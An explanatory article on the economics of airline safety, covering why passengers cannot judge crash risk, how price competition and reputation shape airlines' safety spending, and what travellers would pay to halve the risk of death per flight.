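# Consumer choice, price competition and the politics of safety regulation in aviation and other markets

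## Why safety is hard to buy and sell

The economics of product safety studies how much firms spend on preventing accidents, and whether buyers, courts and governments push them towards spending the right amount. Economists treat safety as one quality of a product among several. Airline passengers value it, as they value legroom and punctuality, and it costs the airline money. Buyers who can see a price can rarely see a small difference in the risk of death, so firms may spend too little on safety. Governments may also spend too little, because voters seldom notice the accident that a policy prevented. Commercial aviation is a good test case because federal investigators study its crashes closely and the United States deregulated air fares in 1978 while keeping its safety rules.

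### A quality that is a probability

Passengers buy a chance of arriving alive, which on a large airline is very close to one. Flight Safety Foundation's *Steady Improvement* reports that Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT estimated the worldwide risk of death at one in 13.7 million boardings for 2018 to 2022, down from one in 7.9 million in the decade before.

When the risk is this low, a traveller learns almost nothing about an airline's safety from one uneventful flight. Suppose she thinks the airline is equally likely to have an average risk or one ten times higher. After one safe flight, her confidence that the risk is average should rise from 50 per cent to about 50.00002 per cent.

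Passengers can learn little about the risk of a crash from even a lifetime of flying. If an event has not happened in n trials, we can be 95 per cent confident that its probability per trial, p, is below roughly 3/n, the solution of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. The statistician Hanley published this "rule of three" in 1983, and *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* urges surgeons to learn it before they call a technique safe. Somebody who flies every week for forty years without a crash has taken about 2,080 flights, so she can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only risks above about one in 690 per flight. To rule out a risk above one in 13.7 million, she would need some 41 million uneventful flights.

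Economists sort goods by when a buyer can judge them. A shopper can inspect a search good before paying, and learns about an experience good by using it. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer) gives clothes as an example of the first and wine as an example of the second. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods, which leave the buyer in doubt even after use. Car repair is the usual example, because the customer can tell that the car runs again but not whether it needed the new part. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) reserves the term for cases where the seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs. *How Labeling of Safety and Process Attributes Affects Markets for Food* (Caswell, 1998) applies it to any quality that stays hidden after use, including food safety.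 This wider definition is the useful one for airlines.

*Competition on the Basis of Safety?* (Savage, 2012) classes aviation as a search good because crashes are public knowledge and even someone who has never flown can read about them. That seems half right. Savage also points out that nobody can assess a probability trip by trip, and that a passenger may die on the trip that reveals an airline is unsafe. Caswell's point about labels reconciles the two views, since a truthful label turns a credence quality into a search quality. In 1996 Michael Foods began test-marketing eggs pasteurised in the shell against Salmonella, at a suggested $1.39 a dozen when ordinary eggs averaged $0.85. Shoppers cannot check the pasteurisation, so they must rely on the label when deciding whether to pay the premium. Airline passengers can use accident records in a similar way, but the records are less informative.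 Passengers can spot a notorious carrier, but crashes are too rare to rank the mainstream ones.

A better label would be hard to write because even safety professionals cannot say how much a given amount of training or maintenance reduces the risk of a crash. Savage doubts that an airline can definitively measure its own safety, but it can still judge it better than its passengers can. Economists call this gap between what the seller and the buyer know an information asymmetry.

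### The airline's own sum

An airline pays for safety at two points. It pays for prevention on every flight, through better pilots, more training and rest, extra equipment and proper maintenance, and it pays again if the aircraft crashes. Savage writes the expected safety cost of a flight as

ESC(S) = e(S) + (1 − S)D

where S is the chance of a safe flight, e(S) the cost of prevention and D the airline's loss in a typical crash. D covers the wrecked aircraft, lost staff time, medical bills and whatever compensation the law requires for passengers, cargo owners and people on the ground. It also includes later consequences, discounted to the present: dearer insurance, passengers who stay away, investors who want a higher return.

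Each further step towards perfect safety costs more than the last, so the cost of prevention, e(S), curves upwards, while the expected crash loss falls in a straight line. Their sum is U-shaped. Its lowest point, which Savage labels S_min, is where e′(S) = D, meaning that a little more prevention would cost exactly as much as it saved. An airline that cared only about profit would still go as far as S_min, because up to that point each improvement in safety saves more than it costs. Whether it goes further depends largely on whether passengers notice the difference and will pay for it.

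D leaves out H, the part of the loss that the airline does not bear. The best level of safety for everyone combined satisfies e′(S) = D + H. Since e′(S) rises with S, this level is above S_min whenever H is positive. The table uses invented figures, in which a crash costs the airline $200 million and other people $600 million. Prevention costs $200 per flight at a risk of one crash per million flights, and this cost doubles each time the risk halves. All dollar amounts in the table are per flight.

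| Crashes per million flights | Prevention, e(S) | Airline's expected crash loss, (1 − S)D | Airline's total, ESC(S) | Expected loss to others | Total for everybody |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $50 | $800 | $850 | $2,400 | $3,250 |
| 2 | $100 | $400 | $500 | $1,200 | $1,700 |
| 1 | $200 | $200 | **$400** | $600 | $1,000 |
| 0.5 | $400 | $100 | $500 | $300 | **$800** |
| 0.25 | $800 | $50 | $850 | $150 | $1,000 |

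The airline is best off at one crash per million flights, while everybody together is best off at half that rate. Halving the rate would cost the airline $100 a flight and save other people $300, but the airline has no reason of its own to do it. Halving it again would cost $400 in prevention and save only $200 in losses, so the best number of crashes is above zero. *The Economics of Commercial Transportation Safety* (Savage, 1999) compares this uncomfortable result with economists' findings about congestion and pollution.

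### Four reasons for too little safety

The gap in the table would close under good conditions. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) sets out the standard benchmark. If a company and its customers both know how dangerous a product is, and customers respond rationally, then customers refuse the unsafe product or pay less for it. In aviation, passengers would subtract their own expected losses from the fare they would pay, and H would reduce the airline's revenue. This mechanism can fail in four ways.

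Passengers who cannot tell a safer airline from a less safe one will not pay extra to fly with it. In the extreme case, which economists trace to George Akerlof's 1970 paper on "lemons", no airline offers more than the minimum level of safety, S_min, because none could recover the expense. Savage thinks real airlines do better than that, partly because passengers avoid the notorious ones. Timing makes the problem worse, because an airline saves on maintenance now, while any resulting crash comes at some random later date, if at all. If a carrier with 200,000 flights a year lets its risk double from one to two crashes per million flights, it still has about a two-in-three chance of getting through the next year without a crash, and in the meantime it can charge the same fares as its more careful rivals.

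**Misjudged risk.** People can know about a risk and still disregard it. Savage recounts that in 1996 many passengers kept flying with a low-fare airline known for its poor safety record because they believed that "it will not happen to me". Psychologists find that people overestimate rare and dramatic causes of death, but this opposite error may not improve safety either. In a simple monopoly model that Savage takes from Michael Spence, exaggerated estimates of the risk lead the firm to supply *less* safety than it should, because customers do not give its precautions full credit. The airline's incentive depends on how far passengers' estimate of the danger falls when the real danger falls. Passengers who think flying is very dangerous however well the aircraft are maintained will pay nothing for better maintenance.

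**Harm to third parties.** A crash can hurt people who never bought a ticket, such as those who live under a flight path. Economists call an effect on people outside the sale an externality. A carrier that doesn't have to pay for such harm takes too little care, and because its prices are too low it also sells too much transport. The size of the problem varies widely between industries. According to Savage's figures for 1990 to 1995, US commercial aviation killed an average of 112 people a year, six of them bystanders. Trucking killed 4,911 a year, and about 87 per cent of them were pedestrians or in other vehicles, though many had helped to cause the collision. Going by deaths, harm to third parties is a strong reason to regulate trucks but a fairly weak one to regulate airliners. In aviation, H is mostly the passengers' own loss beyond what their families can recover. The Warsaw Convention,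 for instance, capped awards for international passengers, and relatives are unlikely to feel that any settlement makes up for a death.

**Losses that exceed the firm's assets.** Courts can make a firm pay for harm only while it has money. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) models a party that chooses how much care to take when it could cause more damage than it can pay for. A party with $30,000 in assets treats a $100,000 liability as a $30,000 one. Similarly, an electric utility with assets of a hundred million dollars may plan a nuclear plant that could cause losses in the billions. It may build the plant when it should not, and then spend too little on running it safely. The same problem arises in the table if the airline's owners can lose at most $50 million in a crash. Their cheapest choice moves from one crash per million flights to two, where prevention and expected loss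 are each $100 per flight. Better-informed courts would not fix this, and the distortion grows as the possible loss increases relative to the firm's assets.

### The case that people demand too much

These arguments do not show that flying is too dangerous. Moses and Savage (1990), in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety*, warn against assuming that firms always provide too little safety, because in some models a firm chooses a higher level to build a reputation. They add that it is unclear whether consumers generally overestimate or underestimate the risk of an air accident.

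People also dread plane crashes. When Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues asked people in 1978 about 30 common risks, commercial aviation had the highest dread score, considerably higher than handguns or motorcycles. Respondents felt that a crash was certain to kill and that passengers could do nothing to escape. Savage concludes that people value avoiding a plane crash far more than avoiding a car crash, and that the market should therefore push airlines towards very high levels of safety. Newspaper coverage adds to the dread. Barnett found that, relative to the risk, aviation safety reached the front page of the *New York Times* fifty times as often as any of the other common causes of death in the comparison.

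Fear can also drive public spending. After TWA flight 800 crashed in July 1996, the first batch of recommendations alone was going to cost billions of dollars and threatened long delays at airports, according to *The Economics of Airline Safety and Security* (1997). The FBI found no evidence of a criminal act. Whether such spending is excessive depends on whether the fear reflects a preference or a mistake about the odds. A passenger who knows the odds and still dreads a crash can reasonably pay for extra protection, as she would for anything else she values. If she has the odds wrong, she is paying for protection against a risk that is smaller than she thinks. Driving in the mid-1990s killed about forty times as many people per passenger mile as flying, so a precaution that raises fares enough to make travellers drive instead could cause more deaths than it prevents.

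Economists cannot say whether commercial transport has too much safety or too little, which Savage calls embarrassing in a 1999 chapter. They would need to know how customers' tastes for safety vary and how many crashes an extra dollar of prevention averts, but they have poor data on both.

### Who does what in US aviation

Until 1978 a federal agency, the Civil Aeronautics Board, controlled the fares US airlines charged and decided which airlines could enter the market. Economic deregulation ended that control but kept the safety rules. Rose (1991), in *Fear of Flying?*, describes the worry that followed: airlines competing on price had let visible service slip, so they might also be cutting back on safety, which passengers could not see. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets minimum safety standards, certifies airlines and aircraft before they may carry passengers, and inspects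 them afterwards. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a separate agency, investigates crashes and recommends changes but cannot impose them. Injured passengers can seek compensation in court, where they must show negligence, meaning that the airline took too little care, though Savage reports that the standard of proof is low enough for carriers nearly always to pay. In most modes of transport the government also requires carriers to hold insurance, so that victims get some compensation even if the firm is bankrupt. Savage treats these arrangements as complements, since each addresses only some of the ways a market can fail. Direct regulation addresses the widest range of failures and is the only arrangement that helps passengers who know the risk and disregard it.

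## How price competition acts on safety

The effect of price competition on safety depends on whether passengers can tell which airline is safer. If they can, two rival airlines both make more money by offering different levels of safety at different fares. If they can't, an airline that spends more than its rivals on safety can't recover the extra cost. Savage models both cases with two airlines that share a route.

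### Two airlines and well-informed passengers

The airlines fly at the same times and offer the same seats and service, so passengers compare only fares and safety. A passenger who flies gets a net benefit of

U = v − θ(1 − S) − p

Here v is what the trip is worth to her apart from safety, 1 − S is the chance of a crash, p is the fare, and θ measures in dollars how much she minds being in a crash. If crashes are always fatal, θ is her value of a statistical life (VSL), which is the most she would pay for a small cut in her risk of death, divided by the size of the cut. Someone with a θ of $10 million would pay up to $1 to cut her risk by 1 in 10 million.

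Call the safer airline H and the other L. A passenger is indifferent between them when the extra safety is worth exactly the extra fare, which happens at

θ = (pH − pL)/(SH − SL)

Passengers with a higher θ fly with H, and those with a lower θ fly with L. Savage assumes that v is large enough for everyone to fly with either H or L.

The airlines choose their safety first and their fares second. If H raises its fare slightly, it earns more from each passenger it keeps, but its least worried passengers switch to L. L faces a similar trade-off. Write c for each airline's cost per passenger, and suppose that passengers' values are spread evenly between θmin and θmax. Neither airline can then gain by changing its fare when

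pH = (2cH + cL)/3 + (2θmax − θmin)(SH − SL)/3

pL = (cH + 2cL)/3 + (θmax − 2θmin)(SH − SL)/3

In an example with invented figures, θ ranges from $8 million to $20 million. H's risk is 1 in 10 million lower, which is worth 80 cents to the least worried passenger and $2 to the most worried. The extra safety costs H 30 cents per passenger, after subtracting what it saves on crashes.

| | Safer airline (H) | Less safe airline (L) |
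|---|---|---|
| Cost per passenger | $100.30 | $100.00 |
| Fare | $101.27 | $100.23 |
| Profit per passenger carried | $0.97 | $0.23 |
| Share of passengers | 81% | 19% |
| Profit per 1,000 passengers on the route | $779 | $45 |

The fares differ by about $1.03, so the indifferent passenger has a θ of $10.3 million. L makes much less than H, but more than it would by copying H, because passengers choosing between two equally safe airlines would take the cheaper one, and each airline would undercut the other until fares fell to cost. This applies a general result about quality from Shaked and Sutton's *Relaxing price competition through product differentiation* (1982). In their model, exactly two firms enter the market, choose different products and both make a profit.

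Both airlines' margins grow with the gap in safety between them. If doubling the gap doubled the cost of providing it, both margins would double. Savage concludes that the airlines should make their safety as different as they can, though the rising cost of prevention must limit how far they can go.

Even with perfect information, some passengers end up with less safety than they would have bought at cost. All of them value the extra safety at more than the 30 cents it costs to provide, so all of them should be flying with H. About a fifth fly with L because H charges $1.03 more. H can charge that much because differences in safety protect the airlines from price competition.

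Savage applies Harold Hotelling's 1929 model to the years when regulators set air fares. In this model, two airlines that can't compete on price each move their safety level closer to the middle of passengers' tastes to win customers from the other, until both offer the same level. By this reasoning, the end of fare control in 1978 should have led airlines to offer different levels of safety. Moses and Savage point out that this could benefit travellers who would accept slightly less safety for a much lower fare, since they could not buy such a ticket under the old rules.

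Passengers must also differ enough in how much they value safety. If θ ran from $12 million to $20 million in the example, L would have to charge $99.97 to compete, which is below its cost, so it would leave the route. Savage knew of no survey measuring how much airline passengers differ, but he expected them to differ a good deal, since some people replace their tyres late or cycle without a helmet and others do not.

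### The same airlines without the information

Now suppose passengers cannot tell H from L. They know that one airline may be safer but not which, so they choose by fare. L can profitably charge anything above $100. If H matches a fare of $100, it loses 30 cents on every passenger, and if it charges $100.30, its passengers go to L. H can match L's fare without losing money only by dropping the precaution.

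The precaution would cost $3 million for every 10 million passengers and prevent one death on average. Together, those passengers value it at about $14 million. Each would gladly pay the 30 cents, but if they can't tell which airline has taken the precaution, they have no reason to choose the one that charges more.

H would gain little from greater public confidence in flying as a whole. If ten airlines of equal size share the market and only H takes the precaution, the average risk falls by just 1 in 100 million. That is worth 14 cents to the average passenger, less than half the cost of the precaution, and it makes the other nine airlines' tickets more attractive too. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) identified this problem in any market where buyers judge a seller by the average for its group. A seller who offers better quality pays the whole cost but shares the reward with the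 rest of the group.

Akerlof's main example is the used-car market, where the problem can stop trade altogether. Suppose that cars' values to their owners are spread evenly between nothing and $2,000, and that each car is worth 50% more to a buyer than to its owner. Every car should be sold, but only the owners know what their cars are worth. At a price of $1,000, owners keep any car worth more than that to them. The cars on offer are worth $500 on average to their owners and $750 to buyers, so nobody will pay $1,000. If the price falls, more owners withdraw their better cars. At every price, the cars on offer are worth on average only three-quarters of the price to buyers, so no sale takes place.

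Akerlof's owners cannot change the quality of their cars, whereas an airline chooses how much to spend on training and maintenance. In the airline version, every carrier therefore ends up at the lowest level of safety worth providing, S_min, and passengers still fly. The argument also assumes that sellers cannot vouch for their quality, but Akerlof lists several ways they can, including guarantees, brand names, chains and licences. Guarantees are of limited use when a crash can kill the passenger, but airlines do have brands and need licences.

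Buyers' inability to see how much care a firm takes is enough to produce too little safety, with or without competition. *Economic Analysis of Products Liability* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2010) starts with buyers who can see the firm's care and who subtract their own expected losses from what they will pay. The firm then gains by minimising the sum of its production costs, its liability costs and its customers' losses. A monopolist and a firm in a competitive market choose the same level of care, although the monopolist sells less. If buyers cannot see the care and the firm is not liable for harm, the price depends only on how much care buyers expect, so the firm takes the minimum and buyers expect it to. These results assume that the cost of care rises in proportion to output, which is doubtful for an airline that pays for a simulator once and uses it for years.

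Passengers might take a shabby cabin as a sign that an airline also neglects its engines. They may learn something this way about a small carrier, but probably little about a large one. Savage reports that Rhoades and Waguespack compared service complaints with safety problems at nine major US airlines between 1991 and 1997 and found no correlation. Among 21 regional airlines, however, those with more complaints tended to have more safety incidents.

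A high fare could also be a sign of safety. In a monopoly model that Daughety and Reinganum describe, a firm with a safe product can charge so much that a firm with a dangerous one would not match the price. The high price drives away customers, and the dangerous firm loses more profit on each lost customer because its product costs less to make. But air fares vary with the season, the booking date and the number of empty seats, so a traveller cannot detect the 30 cents that pay for better maintenance.

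Airlines could also publish their safety records. If publication is free and buyers trust the figures, the safest firm will publish to earn a higher price, then the second safest, and so on until buyers can identify the worst firms by their silence. This process is the reverse of Akerlof's, but it fails if firms cannot measure their safety convincingly, and Savage doubts that airlines can. He adds that advertising a lower crash rate seems unseemly and may put people off flying. Airlines hint at safety instead, for instance by praising the experience of their mechanics.

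### When passengers misjudge the risk

In Michael Spence's 1977 model of buyers who misjudge a product's reliability, the seller's incentive to improve it depends on how closely buyers' estimates follow the real risk. *Product Reliability, Warranties and Producer Liability, and Advertising* (Scheffman and Appelbaum, 1980) uses Spence's notation, in which s is the true reliability and r(s) is what buyers believe it to be. Suppose that all passengers place the same value, θ, on each unit of risk removed, and that the airline bears none of their losses. Ideally, the airline would improve safety until the next improvement cost θ per unit of risk removed. Instead, it stops when the cost reaches θ times r′(s), the rate at which passengers' beliefs change as true reliability changes.

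A passenger with a θ of $14 million will pay $1.40 more for the precaution that cuts her risk by 1 in 10 million if she notices the whole improvement. If her estimate falls by only a fifth as much as the real risk, she will pay 28 cents more, just short of the 30-cent cost. Exaggerated fears lead to too little safety when they respond this weakly to changes in the real risk. But if she always believes the risk to be ten times what it is, a cut of 1 in 10 million looks to her like a cut of 1 in a million. She would pay $14 for it, so the airline has a reason to provide too much safety.

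Spence assumed that consumers' beliefs about a product depend only on its true reliability. Scheffman and Appelbaum call this a major weakness, because sellers can also influence beliefs through advertising and warranties. In their competitive model, truthful advertising is never profitable, though misleading advertising can be. A firm whose customers overrate its product would have to pay to correct them and then cut its price or offer a better warranty. Customers who underrate the product have already bought so much warranty cover that learning it is more reliable is worth nothing to them. This second result applies poorly to aviation, because no airline sells a warranty that fully compensates passengers for their own deaths. The model also leaves out reputation, which could make honesty profitable.

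### A price that makes honesty pay

An airline that secretly cuts safety may lose customers when they find out. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out when the threat of losing customers is enough to keep a firm honest. They assumed that courts don't enforce contracts and that firms don't value honesty for its own sake. In their model, customers know what good quality costs to produce but can't judge a product's quality before they buy it. If a firm cheats one customer, all customers know by the next period and never trust the firm again.

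Even under these generous assumptions, ordinary price competition makes every firm cheat. It pushes the price down to cost, so an honest firm expects no profit from future sales and has nothing to lose. Honesty pays only if the price is above cost. Suppose, to simplify, that a firm sells the same amount whether it cheats or not. Cheating saves it k on each sale, the price exceeds the cost of good quality by m, and the interest rate is r per period. An honest firm earns m in every period, while a cheat earns m + k once and then nothing. Honesty is the better choice if

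m ≥ rk

Klein and Leffler describe the premium m as "protection money" that customers pay for good quality, and they expect customers to distrust a price too low to include it. *Reputation and Product Quality* (Allen, 1984) similarly finds that firms may refuse to cut prices because buyers would conclude that cheating on quality had become the more profitable choice. In these models, fierce competition on fares therefore endangers safety, since it can eliminate the profits that an airline would lose by cheating.

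Such profits should attract new firms. Klein and Leffler argue that firms compete them away by spending on things they could not resell, such as a logo or an advertising campaign. This spending works like a deposit that the firm forfeits if customers leave. Even when an expensive advertisement contains no information, buyers can infer that the firm expects to keep its customers, because otherwise it could not afford the advertisement. An airline's spending on its brand would work better as a deposit than its spending on aircraft, which it can resell to other airlines.

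Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, reaches the same premium by another route. A firm's reputation this period is the quality it supplied last period, and the price of quality q settles at

p(q) = c(q) + r[c(q) − c(q₀)]

where q₀ is the lowest quality allowed. New firms start with no reputation, so they must sell good products at the price of the worst ones until customers learn better. The premium they earn later exactly repays that early loss. What looks like an unfair profit for an established firm is then a normal return on the cost of building its name.

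Shapiro also allows for qualities that buyers may fail to notice even after a purchase, and gives safety features as an example. If γ is the chance that the true quality stays hidden in any one period, r in the formula becomes r/(1 − γ). The next table applies this to the 30-cent precaution, with an interest rate of 5 per cent a year and a $100 fare on an airline at the minimum level of safety. θ again ranges from $8 million to $20 million.

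| Yearly chance that passengers learn the airline's true safety | Premium needed to keep it honest | Premium plus the 30-cent cost | Passengers willing to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | $0.02 | $0.32 | All |
| 1 in 10 | $0.15 | $0.45 | All |
| 1 in 50 | $0.75 | $1.05 | 79% |
| 1 in 100 | $1.50 | $1.80 | 17% |
| 1 in 200 | $3.00 | $3.30 | None |

Reputation helps maintain the quality of restaurant meals well, since regular customers soon notice a decline. It is less effective for airline safety because crashes are so rare. If an airline makes 200,000 flights a year and drops a precaution, raising the crash risk by 1 in 10 million per flight, it will have one more crash every 50 years on average. Passengers could not tell that crash from one that would have happened anyway, so 1 in 50 is an optimistic estimate of their chance of learning the truth in a given year. Reputation therefore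 gives airlines less reason to improve safety as flying gets safer.

Delay reduces quality even in less extreme cases. In *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation*, Shapiro (1982) shows that firms choose a lower quality than they would if buyers were fully informed, because reputation rewards good quality only after a lag. Word of mouth does not solve this problem for airlines. In Rogerson's (1983) model in *Reputation and Product Quality*, good firms gain customers because fewer of their existing ones leave dissatisfied, but almost everyone who flies on a badly maintained aircraft lands safely and has no reason to be dissatisfied.

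A legal minimum standard makes reputation work better. If the law already requires airlines to spend 20 of the 30 cents, an airline that cheats can save only 10 cents, and every premium in the table falls by two-thirds. Passengers who want a very safe airline can then fly on one for less. Those who would have preferred a cheaper, riskier flight lose out, and Shapiro finds that even the best possible standard leaves some people worse off in this way. Savage similarly argues that a government that sets a minimum standard for airlines has implicitly decided that some people should stay at home rather than fly at a risk they would have accepted.

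### Airlines that cut safety, knowingly or not

The threat of losing customers works only if the firm expects to stay in business. Klein and Leffler note that no price premium, however large, keeps a firm honest in a period that everyone knows is its last. Customers would refuse to pay for quality in that period, so the firm would have nothing to protect in the period before. The same reasoning applies to every earlier period, so customers would never trust the firm. If nobody knows when the firm will close, a premium may still work, but the firm gives less weight to future profits as its prospects worsen.

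The premium needed to keep an airline honest can rise sharply when the airline is near bankruptcy. If it has a 1-in-5 chance of failing each year and passengers have a 1-in-50 chance of learning how safe it really is, the premium rises from 75 cents to about $4.70 per passenger. That is more than twice what the most worried passenger in the example would pay for the precaution. The airline's owners also stand to lose less from a crash, because a bankrupt firm cannot pay its victims in full.

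Savage uses the term "avaricious cheating" for an airline that saves on maintenance now and relies on bankruptcy to protect it from the cost of a crash later. He also offers a less callous explanation, that managers may hope the savings will keep the company going until business improves and they can spend properly again. Healthy airlines can face similar temptations when managers want to lift the share price, attract a buyer or show that a merger has cut costs as promised. In all these cases the airline keeps charging the normal fare, because a discount might reveal the cuts.

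Managers of a struggling airline who expect it to recover still have a strong reason to be careful, because a crash could put it out of business. Studies of the link between airline finances and accidents have produced mixed results, though the link is clearer at small carriers than at large ones.

Managers can also cut safety without meaning to. Savage cites John Nance's 1986 argument that a vice president of maintenance would struggle to resist a request for savings, because nobody could say how much risk a particular cut would add. The psychologist James Reason compares an organisation's defences against accidents to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, and an accident happens only when the holes in all the slices line up. A company can therefore remove a defence and see no change in its accident record for years.

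Suppose an airline has four independent defences on every flight, and each fails once in 100 flights. All four will fail together once in 100 million flights. If the airline drops one to save money, a crash becomes a hundred times more likely, at one in a million. With 200,000 flights a year, the airline still has an 82 per cent chance of getting through the next year without a crash. If it does, the managers will see lower costs and a perfect safety record, and may well conclude that the fourth defence was a waste of money. Real defences are less independent than this, because a bad management culture can weaken several at once.

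New airlines are especially prone to this kind of mistake. Their managers may want to be as safe as the established carriers but spend too little on prevention because they lack experience, and find out only after a crash. Better information for passengers would do little to help, because even the airline does not know that it has become less safe. This problem needs a different remedy from deliberate cheating, such as an inspector who knows what other airlines do.

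### Is there a race to the bottom?

If hidden information left nothing else to restrain airlines, they would all compete down to S_min. Savage thinks this has not happened, because commercial aviation is extremely safe. But a good record alone does not show that airlines are above S_min, because a crash costs an airline so much that even S_min could be very safe by the standards of most other activities. Nobody has measured S_min. The law also sets a floor, which may well be higher.

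Passengers can spot a notorious airline but cannot rank the ordinary ones, so each airline has a reason not to fall far behind its rivals on safety but almost no reason to get ahead. Airlines should therefore have similar safety records, and the large ones appear to. According to Savage, most mainstream American carriers have statistically indistinguishable safety records, and statisticians usually find the same when they compare similar airlines within a region.

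Several other explanations fit the clustering equally well. Passengers may have similar tastes, or safety rules may have eliminated the lowest levels of safety. Airlines may also find it easier to stand out through schedules, legroom and frequent-flier schemes, which passengers can compare for themselves.

The records may also look alike simply because crashes are so rare. Suppose two airlines each make five million flights in a decade, one with a risk of one fatal crash per 10 million flights and the other with twice that risk. The safer airline has a 61 per cent chance of a decade without a fatal crash, and the other has a 37 per cent chance. Two spotless records would therefore not show that the airlines were equally safe. The evidence rules out a large airline that is far worse than its peers, but an airline could easily be twice as dangerous without its record showing it.

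The differences between groups of countries are much larger. Barnett, quoted by Savage, estimated that the risk of death per flight from 2000 to 2007 was about 1 in 14 million in traditional first-world countries, 1 in 2 million in newly industrialised or newly rich ones, and 1 in 800,000 in the rest of the developing world. Barnett found no statistically significant differences within each group. US airlines had been competing on fares for more than twenty years by then, so price competition is compatible with a very low risk. Savage attributes the gap to conditions in poorer countries, where people face higher risks of every kind.

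Airlines from the safest and least safe groups sometimes compete on the same intercontinental route, which comes close to the model of H and L. On Barnett's figures, passengers who value avoiding death at $8 million to $20 million should want a discount of about $9 to $24 to take the riskier flight. That is small relative to a long-haul fare, and ordinary fare changes could easily hide it. Savage suggested in 2012 that researchers use such routes to test whether the riskier airline has to charge less.

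## What people will pay for safety

Whether a riskier airline has to charge less depends on how much passengers would pay to avoid the extra risk. Economists usually express this as the value of a statistical life (VSL), the θ of the two-airline example. *The Value of a Statistical Life* (Andersson and Treich, 2009) gives the example of a city of 100,000 people where road accidents kill five people a year. A road project would reduce that to two, and each resident is willing to pay $150 a year for it. Together they would pay $15 million to prevent three deaths, so the VSL is $5 million. The project lowers each resident's risk of death by 3 in 100,000, and dividing $150 by that reduction also gives $5 million.

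Nobody knows in advance which three residents the project will save, and the figure does not tell us what anyone would pay to escape certain death. It is a rate of exchange between money and small risks. In the standard model, a person with wealth w survives the period with probability p. Her wealth gives her utility u(w) if she lives and v(w) if she dies, since she may care about her heirs. Her VSL is then

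VSL = [u(w) − v(w)] / [p·u′(w) + (1 − p)·v′(w)]

The numerator is what she loses by dying, and the denominator is how much an extra dollar is worth to her on average. Richer people have a higher VSL because they have more to lose and miss each dollar less. People who face a high risk of death also have a higher VSL, because money is less use to them if they die. Economists call this the dead-anyway effect, and it hardly matters in air travel, where p is almost one.

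### What halving the risk of a flight is worth

Since March 2026, the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) has set the value of a statistical life (VSL) at $14.2 million for analyses with a 2025 base year. The figure for 2012 was $9.1 million, and the department raises it in line with prices and real incomes. Barnett and Reig Torra put the worldwide risk of death at 1 in 13.7 million per boarding. Halving that would remove a risk of 1 in 27.4 million, which at the official VSL is worth 52 cents to a passenger per boarding.

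The value was much higher when flying was more dangerous. The next table applies the same $14.2 million to Barnett's estimates for earlier decades, which MIT News reports in *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*. It also applies the figure to the two safer of Barnett and Reig Torra's three groups of countries.

| Period and region | Risk of death per boarding | Value of halving it |
|---|---|---|
| 1968–1977, world | 1 in 350,000 | $20.29 |
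| 1988–1997, world | 1 in 1.3 million | $5.46 |
| 1998–2007, world | 1 in 2.7 million | $2.63 |
| 2018–2022, world | 1 in 13.7 million | $0.52 |
| 2018–2022, two safer groups | about 1 in 80 million | $0.09 |

Each time the risk halves, the next halving is worth half as much to the passenger. An airline that could have charged $20 for halving the risk in the 1970s could now charge 52 cents, even if every passenger fully understood the difference.

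Fares differ by far more than 52 cents from one day to the next. Looking up safety records would not even be worth the time for most people, because a minute spent comparing them is worth more than 52 cents to anyone who values her time at more than about $31 an hour.

About four billion people flew on scheduled flights in 2017, according to *Airline Safety* (Barnett 2019). If each would pay 52 cents to halve the risk, the reduction would be worth $2.1 billion a year and would prevent about 146 deaths. The dollar figure is too high if the average passenger is poorer than the average American. Andersson and Treich report that a 10 per cent rise in income usually raises the VSL by between 0 and 10 per cent. At the top of that range, a passenger with a quarter of the average American income would pay 13 cents.

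The 52 cents also depends on the VSL, and economists' estimates of that differ by a factor of five or more. But even the highest credible estimate would not make the sum large enough to determine which ticket someone buys.

Avoiding the extra risk of flying in poor countries rather than rich ones is worth more to passengers, though less than on Barnett's older figures. In 2018 to 2022 the risk per boarding in the least safe group of countries was 36.5 times that in the safest, and avoiding the extra risk was worth about $6.30. But a passenger comparing two airlines on the same intercontinental route may not face that difference. Barnett (2019) looked at flights between traditional First World cities and cities elsewhere from 2000 to 2015. The risk of death per flight was 1 in 2 million on First World airlines and slightly lower, 1 in 2.5 million, on the others. Barnett's rule of thumb is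 that safety is very rarely a reason to prefer one of two airlines competing on a route, and that low-cost carriers are no less safe than established ones. If that is right, Savage's proposed test on these routes should find no discount for the foreign airline, unless passengers wrongly judge it by its country's average.

### What passengers say they would pay

In surveys, people put a much higher price on safety in the air. *Willingness to pay for safety improvements in passenger air travel* (Molin, Blangé and colleagues, 2017) describes two linked experiments with 161 air passengers in the Netherlands. The researchers reasoned that passengers can't make much sense of probabilities this small, so they measured how safe a flight feels. In the first experiment, passengers rated the safety of imaginary flights from 1 to 7. The flights differed in the airline's safety index score, fatal accident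 history and whether it was a low-cost carrier, and in whether the route crossed water, a conflict area or bad weather. In the second, passengers chose between flights that differed in ticket price, perceived safety and other features. Combining the results gives the price passengers put on each feature.

*Willingness to Pay for Safety Improvements in Passenger Air Travel* (2017), the conference version of the same paper, reports that the average passenger would pay €237 for one more point of perceived safety when the flight seemed unsafe, and €72 when it already seemed safe. The three airline features affected the ratings more than the three route features.

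These sums are hard to reconcile with the actual risk. Treating a euro as a dollar for simplicity, someone with a VSL of $14.2 million should pay €72 to remove a risk of death of about 1 in 200,000. The whole risk of an average flight is only about a seventieth of that. The passengers may have greatly overestimated the danger, or they may have been paying to feel at ease on board. They also weren't spending real money. The study used a convenience sample, so the averages may not hold for Dutch passengers in general, but an unrepresentative sample couldn't plausibly explain the gap between €72 and 52 cents.

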